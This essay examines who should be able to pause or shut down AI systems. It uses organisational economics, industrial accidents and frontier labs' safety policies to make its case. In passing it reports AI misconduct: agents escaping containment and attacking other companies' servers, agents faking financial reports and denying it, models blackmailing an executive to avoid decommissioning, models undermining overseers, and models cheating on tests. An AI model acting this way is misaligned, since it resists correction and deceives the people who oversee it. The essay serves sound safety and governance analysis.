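If any one member of a large group can shut down an AI system, the group will do so too often, even if everyone in it is well informed and means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group in which any member can take an action alone, and does so if she estimates that its overall value is positive. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. Since one person is enough, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the true value in a larger group.

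In the paper's main example, the errors in people's estimates of an action's value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single person takes the action by mistake about 16 percent of the time. With four people, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one does. The average of their estimates would get more accurate as the group grew, provided their errors were uncorrelated, but any one person can still act regardless of the average.

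The same problem occurs in reverse when any one member can block something the others want. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Stopping an AI system is another example, because the most pessimistic person can halt work that everyone else thinks should continue.

Their remedy is for people to be more reluctant to act alone. They can share their evidence first or, if there is no time, ask what they would believe if everyone else disagreed with them. In one version of the model, a person in a group of two should act alone only if the action looks at least 0.54 standard deviations better than neutral. In a group of four, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. Sah and Stiglitz reach a similar result for committees. As a committee grows, the number of votes it requires should also rise, but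 by less than one for each new member.

This advice can be dangerous in an emergency. When one person in a group of five raises an alarm, the chance of danger is 0.8 percent only if the other four have looked. If nobody else has looked, the same alarm raises the chance from 1 percent to 23 percent. An operator on a night shift may not know whether her colleagues have looked. If she treats their silence as disagreement when they are asleep, she may let a dangerous system run.

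The curse matters much less for a short pause than for deleting a model's weights. Bostrom and colleagues write that it is milder for actions that people can undo, although undoing them takes resources and people who disagree can waste effort reversing each other's decisions. In the break-even calculation, N is small for a pause. If colleagues can review the evidence within ten minutes and let the system continue, a false alarm interrupts work for ten minutes. A needless deletion could destroy a model that took months to train. It therefore makes sense to let any one person pause a system but require broad agreement to delete it.

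The unilateralist's curse also applies to restarting. If the system is dangerous and each of five people independently has a 40 percent chance of missing this, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of them would restart it. An organisation that lets anyone stop a system should not let the same people restart it just as easily.

The practical case for the unilateralist's curse is weaker than the mathematical one. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not support their principle. In the model, a group acts too often if its members ignore the curse, but people who fear blame for acting alone may already be too reluctant to act. This seems plausible in a company where a shutdown visibly costs money.

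### When to delegate the decision

All these models assume that everyone wants the same outcome. In practice, an executive may care more about revenue, and an operator more about avoiding blame for an outage. The operator usually knows more about what the system is doing. Economists have studied when a superior should let a better-informed subordinate decide even though their interests differ.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An executive who has the formal right to order a stop but doesn't know what the agents are doing will usually follow the operator's recommendation, so the operator has the real authority. If the executive also delegates the formal right, the operator has more reason to find out what is going on, because nobody can overrule him, but the executive loses control.

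In their model, the executive knows her preferred decision with probability E and the operator knows his with probability e. Let B be the executive's benefit from her preferred decision, and α the share of B she can expect when the operator chooses what he prefers. If she keeps the authority, her expected benefit is B[E + (1 − E)eα], before the cost of her effort. If she delegates, it is B[eα + (1 − e)E].

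If delegation changed nobody's effort, the executive would lose Ee(1 − α)B by delegating. This loss arises only when she and the operator are both informed and want different things. Delegation is better for her if the operator's extra effort more than makes up for it. Suppose, again with fictional numbers, that E is 0.3 and e is 0.5 when she keeps the authority, and that they change to 0.2 and 0.8 when she delegates. If α is 0.8, she gets 0.58B by keeping control and 0.68B by delegating, but if α is 0.5, she gets 0.475B by keeping control and 0.44B by delegating. She does equally well either way when α is about 0.58.

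An executive could also keep the decision and ask the operator for advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that delegating the decision is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the executive's uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that a subordinate with different interests will slant his advice, which distorts the decision much more than letting him make it. This favours letting operators stop an AI system that executives barely understand, unless the operators' interests differ greatly from the executives'. They may well differ that much if an operator's bonus depends on uninterrupted service.

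Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which is a reason not to require an executive's approval for every stop. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) models managers who enjoy holding power. It finds that biased decisions by subordinates are a reason to add layers of approval, while uninformed superiors who refuse to delegate are a reason to remove layers.

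The result on advice can fail if only the subordinate knows how far his interests diverge from the superior's in the case at hand. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested this in a laboratory, with a worker who knew which of three projects was best and a manager who didn't. In three of four possible states the worker and manager wanted the same project, and in the fourth their interests were opposed. Workers almost always told the truth when interests coincided and distorted it mainly when they conflicted, so their advice was more useful than the simplest theory predicted. Managers often kept the decision for themselves. An operator who has no reason to hide a danger may likewise give an executive good advice, though someone still has to reach the executive in time.

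Delegation can also be partial. When managers in the experiment delegated, they could limit the worker's choice of projects, and they set tighter limits when a conflict was more likely. A company can similarly let an operator pause an agent or revoke its credentials without letting her delete the model. Aghion and Tirole describe another arrangement, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the decision later, but at some loss. The superior will then intervene only when the stakes are high enough to justify that loss. For AI systems, this would mean an operator stops the system at once and an executive reviews the stop afterwards.

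## Letting operators stop the system first

If an operator can stop an AI system at once and leave the review to an executive, the shutdown isn't delayed while someone tries to reach the executive. Before the US government set up a special channel for urgent intelligence warnings in 1959, a warning took nine and a half hours to reach the White House, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The channel cut this to less than an hour within a year, and the State Department now runs drills that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. Once the message arrives, somebody senior still has to understand it and decide what to do.

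Operators are also usually the first to see that something is wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the technical staff who work directly with a model to learn of a new danger before anyone else. At OpenAI, on-call staff knew about the agents' message board well before the leaders of the incident response did.

But an operator may see a warning without understanding it. One morning in November 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. The operators blamed water in the vent pipes, a familiar problem, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers, as Perez relates. OpenAI's on-call staff probably made a similar mistake when they took escaping agents for part of a security test. The case for letting operators decide is therefore strongest for stops they can justify without knowing the cause of a warning, such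 as a pause while someone investigates.

### Refusing, recommending and ordering

California's rule for oil refineries divides the power to stop operations quite precisely. The state adopted it after a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond on 6 August 2012. A pipe leaked, and the unit kept running while workers stripped off the pipe's insulation. The pipe then failed, and a cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*.

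The rule has applied since October 2017. In the text that the California Department of Industrial Relations publishes, every refinery must have procedures that guarantee these powers:

| Who | What they may do | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee, including a contractor's | Refuse to perform a task | The task could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm |
| Any employee, including a contractor's | Recommend to the operator in charge that a process shut down, partly or completely | A process safety hazard |
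| The qualified operator in charge of a unit | Shut the process down, partly or completely | A process safety hazard |

The refinery must document every such recommendation and every shutdown, let people report hazards anonymously, and answer written reports within 30 days. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025), a proposed revision of the rule, would leave the three powers unchanged.

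A refinery pipefitter who notices a leak may not know how a sudden shutdown would affect the rest of the unit. The operator in charge should know, and he can act without asking management, so anyone else who wants the unit shut down has to persuade only him.

Federal investigators had asked for a stronger rule than California's. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) repeats an earlier recommendation that workers and their representatives should be able to stop work they think unsafe until the employer resolves the matter or the regulator intervenes. California's version is probably better suited to a plant where a badly ordered shutdown can itself cause an accident. However, the operator in charge can ignore a recommendation to shut down, though the written record means he may have to explain himself later.

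American workers outside California's refineries mostly have only the right to refuse unsafe work. In the leading case, *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two employees of the appliance maker refused to work on an overhead screen they thought was unsafe. Their supervisors sent them home and withheld about six hours' pay, according to *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*, a guide from the Communications Workers of America. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a regulation that protects such a refusal if the worker reasonably fears death or serious injury and reasonably believes that no less drastic alternative is available.

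OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, also requires that the worker acted in good faith and had no reasonable, safe alternative assignment. CWA warns that she may still lose her job if a court later decides she acted unreasonably.

Even a legally protected refusal to work only withdraws one person's labour. A factory may need that labour to run a machine, but an AI agent can keep running without the engineer who is watching it. The law also covers death and serious injury, and an agent that copies files from another company's servers doesn't usually put the engineer at risk of either. A company that wants its engineers to stop dangerous systems therefore has to give them that authority itself.

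### Stops that other people must obey

At Toyota, anyone on the production line may pull a cable, called an andon cord, if they suspect a threat to quality or safety. The line then stops while the team deals with the problem, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes. In practice, it usually keeps moving to the end of the current work station first, and a team leader who fixes the fault before then can cancel the stop. A car factory can let any worker stop the line because a stationary line is safe and a stop loses a few minutes' production. Small defects are also common, so workers get plenty of practice at pulling the cord. An AI engineer might have to halt a major training run once in her career, so she gets no practice unless her employer arranges it.

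Victorian railways had a design that fits AI agents better in one respect, because the person who gave the order to stop could be far from the person who had to carry it out. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, required engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen to carry detonators, small explosive charges that went off when a train ran over them. Any of these men could clip one to the rail near an obstruction. A driver who heard the bang had to stop and then proceed with caution, whatever he thought of the warning. If no further signal followed, he had to assume there was danger.

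An AI company could write the same rule for its staff. If an engineer ordered a pause, the team running the agent would have to obey, and the agent would stay paused if they couldn't reach her to ask why. Without such a rule, the agent tends to keep running when a worried engineer sends a message and nobody replies.

The nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011 shows what can happen when headquarters has authority over a decision that the person on site understands better. On the evening of 12 March, staff under the site manager, Masao Yoshida, were pumping seawater into the first reactor to cool it. A senior executive of TEPCO, which owned the plant, phoned from the prime minister's office and told him to stop because the government had not yet agreed to it. Headquarters took the same view. Japan's official inquiries later established that Yoshida quietly told his staff to keep pumping,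 then announced over the video link that pumping would stop.

He was continuing a safety measure, not shutting a system down, but the choice was similar. Seawater ruins a reactor, so he was giving up a very expensive asset to avoid something worse. TEPCO later concluded that some of the water had leaked into other pipes, so the pumping may have cooled the reactor less than he hoped. He could not have known that at the time, and neither could the people telling him to stop, who objected because the pumping had not been approved.

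Cooling a reactor shouldn't depend on whether the site manager is willing to deceive his superiors, as Yoshida was. A more obedient manager would have turned off the pumps. People also remember Yoshida's defiance because it looks right in hindsight. An organisation that relied on disobedience would also get mistaken disobedience, and headquarters could not tell the difference in the moment. With formal authority, Yoshida could have kept the pumps running openly, and other people could then have checked his reasoning.

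### A training run that any engineer could pause

Hastings-Woodhouse has designed such a scheme for AI. She imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area and centralised it in one project. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could immediately halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. Her examples include a model that tries to break out of its training environment or becomes persuasive enough to manipulate the people overseeing it.

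The engineer would contact a duty officer, a post that rotates among more senior staff. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this officer the "sole intermediary required" to carry out a pause. She doesn't say explicitly that the officer must comply, but a junior engineer wouldn't really have the authority to halt a run if the officer could refuse. The officer would have no contact with the model while on duty, so the model could not persuade the officer not to do the job.

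A pause would then need more senior approval the longer it lasted. In her example, the engineer writes a justification within the hour for the compliance and risk monitoring teams. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board has the final say on whether training resumes. This timetable makes sense because an hour's needless pause costs little, and people with a wider view look at the evidence before a pause becomes costly.

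Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the project might worry about sabotage, since someone who wanted to slow it down could fake a safety concern. The project could instead let staff only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would have to review quickly. She replies that nobody can rule out a danger too fast for such a review. Some people think an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes, which she regards as speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. The most cautious policy is therefore to let everyone pause the system immediately, and to limit the damage from sabotage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

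The reply works well against a lone saboteur. Someone who paused the run for an hour every day would use up about 4 percent of the project's training time, and she would have to sign a new justification each time, so she couldn't keep doing it for long. The argument from speed is weaker than it looks, because immediate authority matters most for dangers that unfold over roughly an hour to a few hours, like the theft of OpenAI's own secrets on 19 July. If a danger became irreversible within minutes, an engineer would probably notice too late, and she would still have to reach the duty officer. If it took days, a ten-minute review of her request would do no harm.

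The duty officer is also a single point of failure. The scheme would need a deputy, and ideally a control that the engineer could use herself if neither of them answered. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that pausing a training run is technically simple and that any delay would come from permissions.

### Why people leave the button alone

Chevron's staff already had more authority in 2012 than California's rule would later require. Company policy gave everyone the authority and responsibility to stop work when an unsafe condition could lead to an undesirable event. Nobody used that authority on the day of the fire, although several people were uneasy about working on a leaking pipe and some recommended shutting the unit down. One of them told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions." Another had suggested that the leak might be higher up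 the pipe than everyone assumed. The managers present answered that this was an emergency, and he dropped the subject, explaining, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

The same policy had worked at Richmond for smaller matters. People stopped jobs when a colleague skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment or worked in dangerous weather. It failed when stopping the job meant shutting down the whole unit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks that workers in this position often believe someone more senior should decide, and that they are reluctant to hold up work or fear reprisal. They also have to decide during the emergency, when the pressure to carry on is greatest.

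California's rule would only partly have solved this. The workers who wanted a shutdown did recommend one, and the rule would have entitled most of them to do no more than that. It does usefully name one person who may order a shutdown, so that workers gathered round a pipe cannot each assume the decision belongs to someone else. But that person could still defer to a manager who insisted on carrying on.

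People often seem reluctant to intervene. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a 2010 RAD Group survey of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who directly intervened in only 39 percent of the unsafe acts they saw. They worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, and they doubted that they could stop the work anyway. In the earlier example, five people watching an AI system caught 99 percent of dangers when any one of them could stop it. If each person who recognised a danger acted on it only 39 percent of the time, they would catch 74 percent. Under majority rule, the share caught would fall from 68 percent to 9 percent.

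The behaviour of airline pilots suggests that better training helps less than one might hope. When an approach to landing is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high, pilots are supposed to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. They have the authority, the rule is clear, and they have practised the manoeuvre. Yet only about 3 percent of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites. A likely reason is that most of the others end in an ordinary landing, so crews come to think the rule is too cautious. Engineers who regularly see AI agents cheat on tests without serious consequences could easily come to the same conclusion.

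The riders at Davis station had no such experience to mislead them, and they didn't need permission or expertise to press the button. According to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on Boston news reports, more than a dozen of them passed Steven McCluskey without pressing it. Two briefly tried to help him, but nobody immediately called the emergency services. The transit authority's inspector had started work at 4:45 and was going through the station's opening tasks.

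Such indifference is unusual. Perez cites a study by Philpot and colleagues, which used security footage from several countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The comparison is loose, because a quarrel in the street is easier to recognise than a man lying at the foot of an escalator before dawn. But the two people who pulled at McCluskey clearly meant to help, and most likely they didn't press the button because they didn't think of it.

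After his death, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders that the buttons were there. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and this time another rider pressed the stop button, Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The woman escaped with an injured hand. The campaign may explain the better outcome, but two accidents are too few to tell. The circumstances were also more favourable in July, because the person who pressed the button was just ahead of her when she reached the bottom, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026).

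Hierarchy probably adds to the reluctance. In *Hierarchical Cultural Values Predict Success and Mortality in High-Stakes Teams*, Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015) analysed the records of 5,104 Himalayan expeditions, with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical cultures got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died on the way. The researchers suggest that hierarchy helps a team coordinate but discourages junior members from speaking up about danger. The pattern did not appear among solo climbers, who have no leader to defer to, which is consistent with this explanation. In an experiment, expert climbers from 27 countries also expected a hierarchical team to coordinate better but share less information.

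The study used a country's values as a stand-in for how its expeditions behaved, so it can't show that any particular climber died because a colleague kept quiet. Countries also differ in many other ways, although the result held when the researchers controlled for a good number of them. The finding about summits matters as much as the one about deaths, because a company that weakened its hierarchy so people felt free to stop things might also get worse at the coordination a complicated shutdown needs.

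People tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias, and their attention fades when the process they are monitoring rarely needs them. An operator waiting for the day when she must press stop is in this position. Perez describes exercises in which AI models tried to undermine the people overseeing them. The models succeeded as much because those people had become inattentive and trusting as because of their own skill. Some overseers make the opposite mistake and override a machine that is right, which is another way operator authority can lead to needless stops.

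Lawmakers have nevertheless relied heavily on human overseers, as in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded, as Perez summarises it, that the policies make the algorithms look legitimate by relying on a check that people cannot perform. This is a serious objection to only naming an operator, but a weaker one to giving her a way to stop the system when a separate alarm goes off, because she then doesn't have to notice every fault by watching.

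Operators who can stop a system are also easy to blame when it fails. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, while the system and the company behind it receive little of it. Something similar happened after a 1999 fire killed four people at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Tosco's managers said that workers had the authority to stop the unsafe job and should have used it.

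The company may therefore punish an operator both for stopping the system needlessly and for failing to stop it when she should have. If it does, the safest course for her personally is to recommend a shutdown to someone senior and walk away, as one of the Chevron workers did.

### Needless alarms

When many people can stop a system, some will misuse that ability. The 219 malicious alarms on Greater Anglia trains in 2018 caused an average delay of about 19 minutes. The Gazette (2019) reports that some passengers had fallen asleep and missed their station. BBC News' *Train emergency alarm delays rise as more passengers call for help* reports rail companies' warning that stopping a train in a non-emergency can disrupt other services on the line and delay medical help for a passenger.

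Railways have long fined passengers for misusing alarms. An alarm handle from 1933 carried a warning of a £5 fine, according to Perez, and the maximum is now £1,000. Misuse continues despite the fines. Between April and early September 2021, passengers on the same railway set off the alarm 89 times, causing 1,032 minutes of delay and nine cancellations. Most of these alarms were malicious, but in 13 percent of cases the passenger wanted help, the East Anglian Daily Times found. Those passengers needed a separate button to ask for help. Similarly, an AI company can avoid some needless stops by giving staff a quick way to ask whether an agent's behaviour is normal.

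The railway figures probably exaggerate how often employees would abuse the power to stop a system. A passenger can disappear into a crowd, but an engineer has to log in, the system can record who paused what, and she has a job to lose. However, she may have motives that a bored passenger lacks, such as a dispute with another team over computing power. Even on the railway, there was less than one malicious alarm a day across the whole network, and the company has kept the alarms.

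Requiring a login also protects against outsiders, like the stranger who persuaded an agent to shut itself down by changing their display name. But if engineers have to find a special password at three in the morning, they will sometimes fail to stop the system. Their ordinary work accounts should be enough for a short pause.

### What operators need in order to act

People who are allowed to stop a system have to know that they can, and they have to practise doing it. Airlines began training junior crew members to challenge their captains after several fatal accidents in the 1970s, and Hastings-Woodhouse credits this approach with transforming aviation safety. An AI company could hold unannounced drills in which an engineer actually pauses a test run and her manager thanks her for it. Managers need these drills as much as engineers do, because at Richmond the workers spoke up and the people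 in charge overruled them.

A clear trigger makes the decision easier for the individual operator. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argues that responders in an emergency should only have to check whether the event meets criteria the company set in advance, rather than weigh the risk themselves. Chevron has since written such a protocol for leaking pipes. For AI agents, one criterion could be that an agent in a sealed environment has reached the internet or another part of the company's network. Under that rule, the on-call staff at OpenAI would have paused the ExploitGym run on 27 June without having to work out what the agents were doing.

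Criteria like this miss an agent that drifts out of bounds through a series of small, sensible-looking steps. Software can help the operator catch these cases. Perez cites work by Dhodapkar and Pishori, whose monitor detected about 95 percent of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. People can also disregard a clear trigger, as pilots do when they ignore an unstable approach. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore. A company could also count how often its triggers occur and how often a stop follows, so that it learns of a 3 percent response rate before an accident happens.

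Promising operators protection from reprisal is easier than providing it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that most US government agencies with channels for dissent formally prohibit retaliation, but that it has occasionally happened anyway, and fear of it has often deterred people from using the channels. A written promise should at least cover stops that turn out to be needless, because an engineer who is protected only when she is right will wait until she is sure. An AI company that pays bonuses for keeping a service running would also be wise to check whether they discourage people from reporting hazards, as refineries must regularly do with their incentive schemes under the California Department of Industrial Relations rule.

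Finally, the stop itself has to be safe. In July 2013 a railway engineer parked a train loaded with crude oil overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut off its fuel and electricity, as the railway's instructions directed, but nobody had made sure that the train would stay in place without the engine. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people, Perez recounts.

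Halting an AI agent halfway through moving a database could likewise leave neither copy complete. Operators can't be expected to think of this at the time, so the engineers who know the system have to work out in advance what a halt would leave unfinished. They can then build a control that pauses the agent and deals with the unfinished work. Machinery standards already require an emergency stop to work with a single human action, and they distinguish between cutting the power at once and winding the machine down first. If an AI system has no such control, the authority to shut it down has to stay with people who know the right order of steps, as it does with the qualified operator in a California refinery.

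## Reserving the decision for executives and boards

An engineer can usually pause one agent for ten minutes without knowing who relies on it. Withdrawing a whole model can affect far more people. According to Perez, hundreds of millions of people use Anthropic's service, and nobody on the night shift knows everything they use it for. Companies tend to leave stops of this size to a senior authority, mostly for good reasons, but those reasons are much weaker grounds for making everyone else wait for permission.

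### What senior people can see and enforce

Executives know more about the company's customers than an operator does, so they can better judge the harm of a needless stop. Suppose an engineer uses the 1 percent threshold from the earlier example, in which a missed stop is 99 times as harmful as a needless one. If hospitals have come to rely on the model without her knowledge, and a needless stop would do ten times the harm she assumes, the right threshold is 10/(99 + 10), or about 9 percent. She would then stop the model too readily.

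The company could give her the missing information, though, by listing the customers who would be in danger without the model, with a fallback for each. That would address most of this argument, but not all of it, because such lists go out of date and customers don't always tell a supplier what they use a model for.

Executives can also keep a stopped agent from running again. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model's output, the agent's access to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different firms often control these places, and stopping the agent at one can leave it working elsewhere. For instance, if someone shuts down the program's server, someone else can restart the program on another machine. An operator may control only one or two of these places. A chief executive can give the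 same order to every team in the company, call her counterpart at the cloud provider, and overrule a team leader who wants his paused job restarted before a deadline. She still can't stop a copy that nobody has found, like the one OpenAI missed until 29 July.

Senior people also answer for the company in law, so it seems fair to let them make the decision, but courts can punish their subordinates too. After Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, the company paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. US courts also sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to 84 months, according to the court records that Perez cites. Legal responsibility is a good reason to give executives a duty to stop a dangerous system, but a poor reason to forbid an engineer to stop one, since a court may hold her responsible too.

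The last argument for senior authority is legitimacy. Shutting down a widely used system harms people who have done nothing wrong, and they can reasonably ask who took the service away and why. An executive can answer them before a court or a parliament, as OpenAI's chief strategy officer did in Australia over the Medicare breach. An engineer can't speak for the company in the same way. But failing to shut down a dangerous system also harms outsiders who weren't consulted. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in whether OpenAI's tests continued. If someone answerable must make the decisions that harm outsiders, they must also make the decision to keep a suspect system running.

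### The platforms next to Piper Alpha

Deferring to senior people takes time, and staff may do it even when they have the authority to act alone. On the night of 6 July 1988, an explosion set fire to Piper Alpha, an oil platform that Occidental Petroleum operated in the North Sea. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, went on producing oil while it burned. This kept up the pressure in the oil pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha, so oil kept leaking into the fire. About twenty minutes after the explosion, the heat burst a gas pipeline from Tartan, and the fire grew enormously. The disaster killed 167 people.

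Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster reported in 1990. The managers of the neighbouring platforms could have shut down production themselves, but Claymore's manager kept producing for about an hour while he consulted the company's staff onshore. Cullen concluded that neither manager was prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to his own. It is hard to say how many lives an earlier shutdown would have saved, since the gas pipelines held a great deal of fuel and nobody could have emptied them quickly.

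Money may have played a part, because a platform that shuts down loses production until it can restart. Habit may have played a part too, since a manager who has always cleared big decisions with headquarters will tend to do so in an emergency, whatever his job description allows. To prevent this, a company has to tell its managers beforehand which events should make them shut down without asking.

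Some of those events will happen at other companies, because agents connect several companies' systems much as the pipelines connected the platforms. During the attack on Hugging Face, the cloud company Modal was in a similar position to Claymore, because the agents were using its equipment in the attack. Modal cut them off at Hugging Face's request, without waiting for anyone to find out whose agents they were.

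### What reaches the boardroom

Even an executive who acts quickly can act only on what she knows, and the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not know about the agents' message board. A board of directors is even further from daily operations and usually learns about the company from the managers it is supposed to supervise.

Anthropic tries to address this problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. The company's experts write a risk report every three to six months and ask colleagues to criticise it, and the board receives both the report and the criticism. At least 200 employees see the full text, so it would be difficult for managers to omit something that many of their staff know. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the officer in charge of it. If a complaint is about that officer's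 conduct, at least one recipient must be a director.

These arrangements suit problems that develop over months. A risk report may describe the models as they stood 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away, so the board could be relying on information that is about seven months old. Anthropic does promise an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Directors get quarterly updates on alleged breaches of the policy, but they get prompt notice only after the company has substantiated a report and found a material safety risk. If agents began stealing passwords, directors would be unlikely to learn of it this way within hours.

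AI systems may also distort the information executives receive. Anthropic warns that AI might come to do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. Perez describes a case study in which AI agents doing financial work under threat of dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it when confronted.

If only one executive can order a shutdown, a system trying to avoid it needs to pressure only that person. In an Anthropic experiment that Perez summarises, leading models worked in a simulated company that was about to decommission them, and they blackmailed the executive responsible in 79 to 96 percent of runs. The set-up was contrived, and a real executive could report the threat. But blackmail would be much less useful to the system if several people could each order a shutdown.

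### Revenue, rivals and other people's losses

An executive who knows all the facts may still wait too long, because the company loses revenue from a stop while outsiders suffer much of the harm from a missed one. Suppose again that a missed stop is 99 times as harmful as a needless one, but the executive counts only a tenth of that harm. The probability of danger at which she would stop the system rises from 1 percent to 1/(9.9 + 1), or about 9 percent.

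That is the same threshold as in the hospital example, where waiting was right. An executive protecting revenue will therefore make the same decisions as one protecting patients, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. It would help if the executive had to write down whom a stop would harm, and someone with no stake in the revenue checked the account.

The head of AI governance at Adobe, a software company, thinks most large companies give the wrong people the authority to shut down an AI system. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, this executive writes that ethics officers and governance councils can raise a problem but generally cannot stop a model, and that the authority tends to belong to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets. Adobe has given each AI system a named owner and set up a steering committee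 that reports to the trust and security organisation, outside the product team.

This is one practitioner's opinion, and the article cites no survey of other companies. The remedy is sensible, because a person who objects to a product should not report to the person whose bonus depends on it. But it may not go far enough, because the "escalation authority" of Adobe's committee could mean only that it can take a dispute to someone more senior, who also has revenue targets.

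Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped this promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations, both of which concern models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

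- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It then delays as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that its risks are contained. Anthropic then delays as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

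Outside these cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies could weaken their standards together if they measure their risk against their competitors'.

Anthropic's argument about careless rivals has little bearing on whether to shut down a system that is misbehaving now, though it is a serious argument when a board is deciding how fast to develop its next model. A company that halts agents while they are breaking into someone else's servers loses a few days' work at most, which hardly helps a rival build anything dangerous. Executives used to deciding the pace of development may apply the same reasoning to a shutdown, which is one reason to let other people make that decision.

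### When the people at the top are the danger

The executives discussed so far were slow, misinformed or biased, but they meant no harm. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers leaders who do mean harm. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that did their work would remove this obstacle. The danger is greater if the systems are loyal to particular leaders, openly or secretly, or if a few people have exclusive access to the most powerful ones.

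If only the chief executive and her chosen deputies may shut down an AI system, nobody else has the authority to stop it when they are the ones misusing it. They could also abuse the shutdown power by withdrawing a model from the public and calling this a safety measure, while keeping private access to gain an advantage over everyone else.

The argument is limited to future systems much more capable than today's. An engineer who sees only her own part of the work might also not recognise preparations for a coup, and a leader could choose loyal engineers. But the precautions take little effort. Several people who don't owe their jobs to the chief executive should be able to order a stop, and the board should know who keeps access to any model that the company withdraws.

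Anthropic accepts part of this. It recommends that once AI can automate research in fields such as weapons or AI itself, companies restrict the ability of all staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to bypass internal rules on using the models. However, the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. That would help only if someone other than the chief executive read the results and could act on them.

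### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

These three companies have each published a framework for managing catastrophic risks from their models. All three frameworks describe how the company decides whether to release a model, but they are much less clear about who would halt one already running.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or someone they appoint decides. The board can reverse that decision. In October 2025, during the Delaware attorney general's review of its restructuring, OpenAI also agreed that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if it was within the company's own risk thresholds.

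OpenAI's framework also covers models in development. If one reaches Critical, the highest level of dangerous capability, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Perez finds that for a model that acts against its developers' intentions, the framework relies on containing the model, such as by restricting its permissions, rather than interrupting it.

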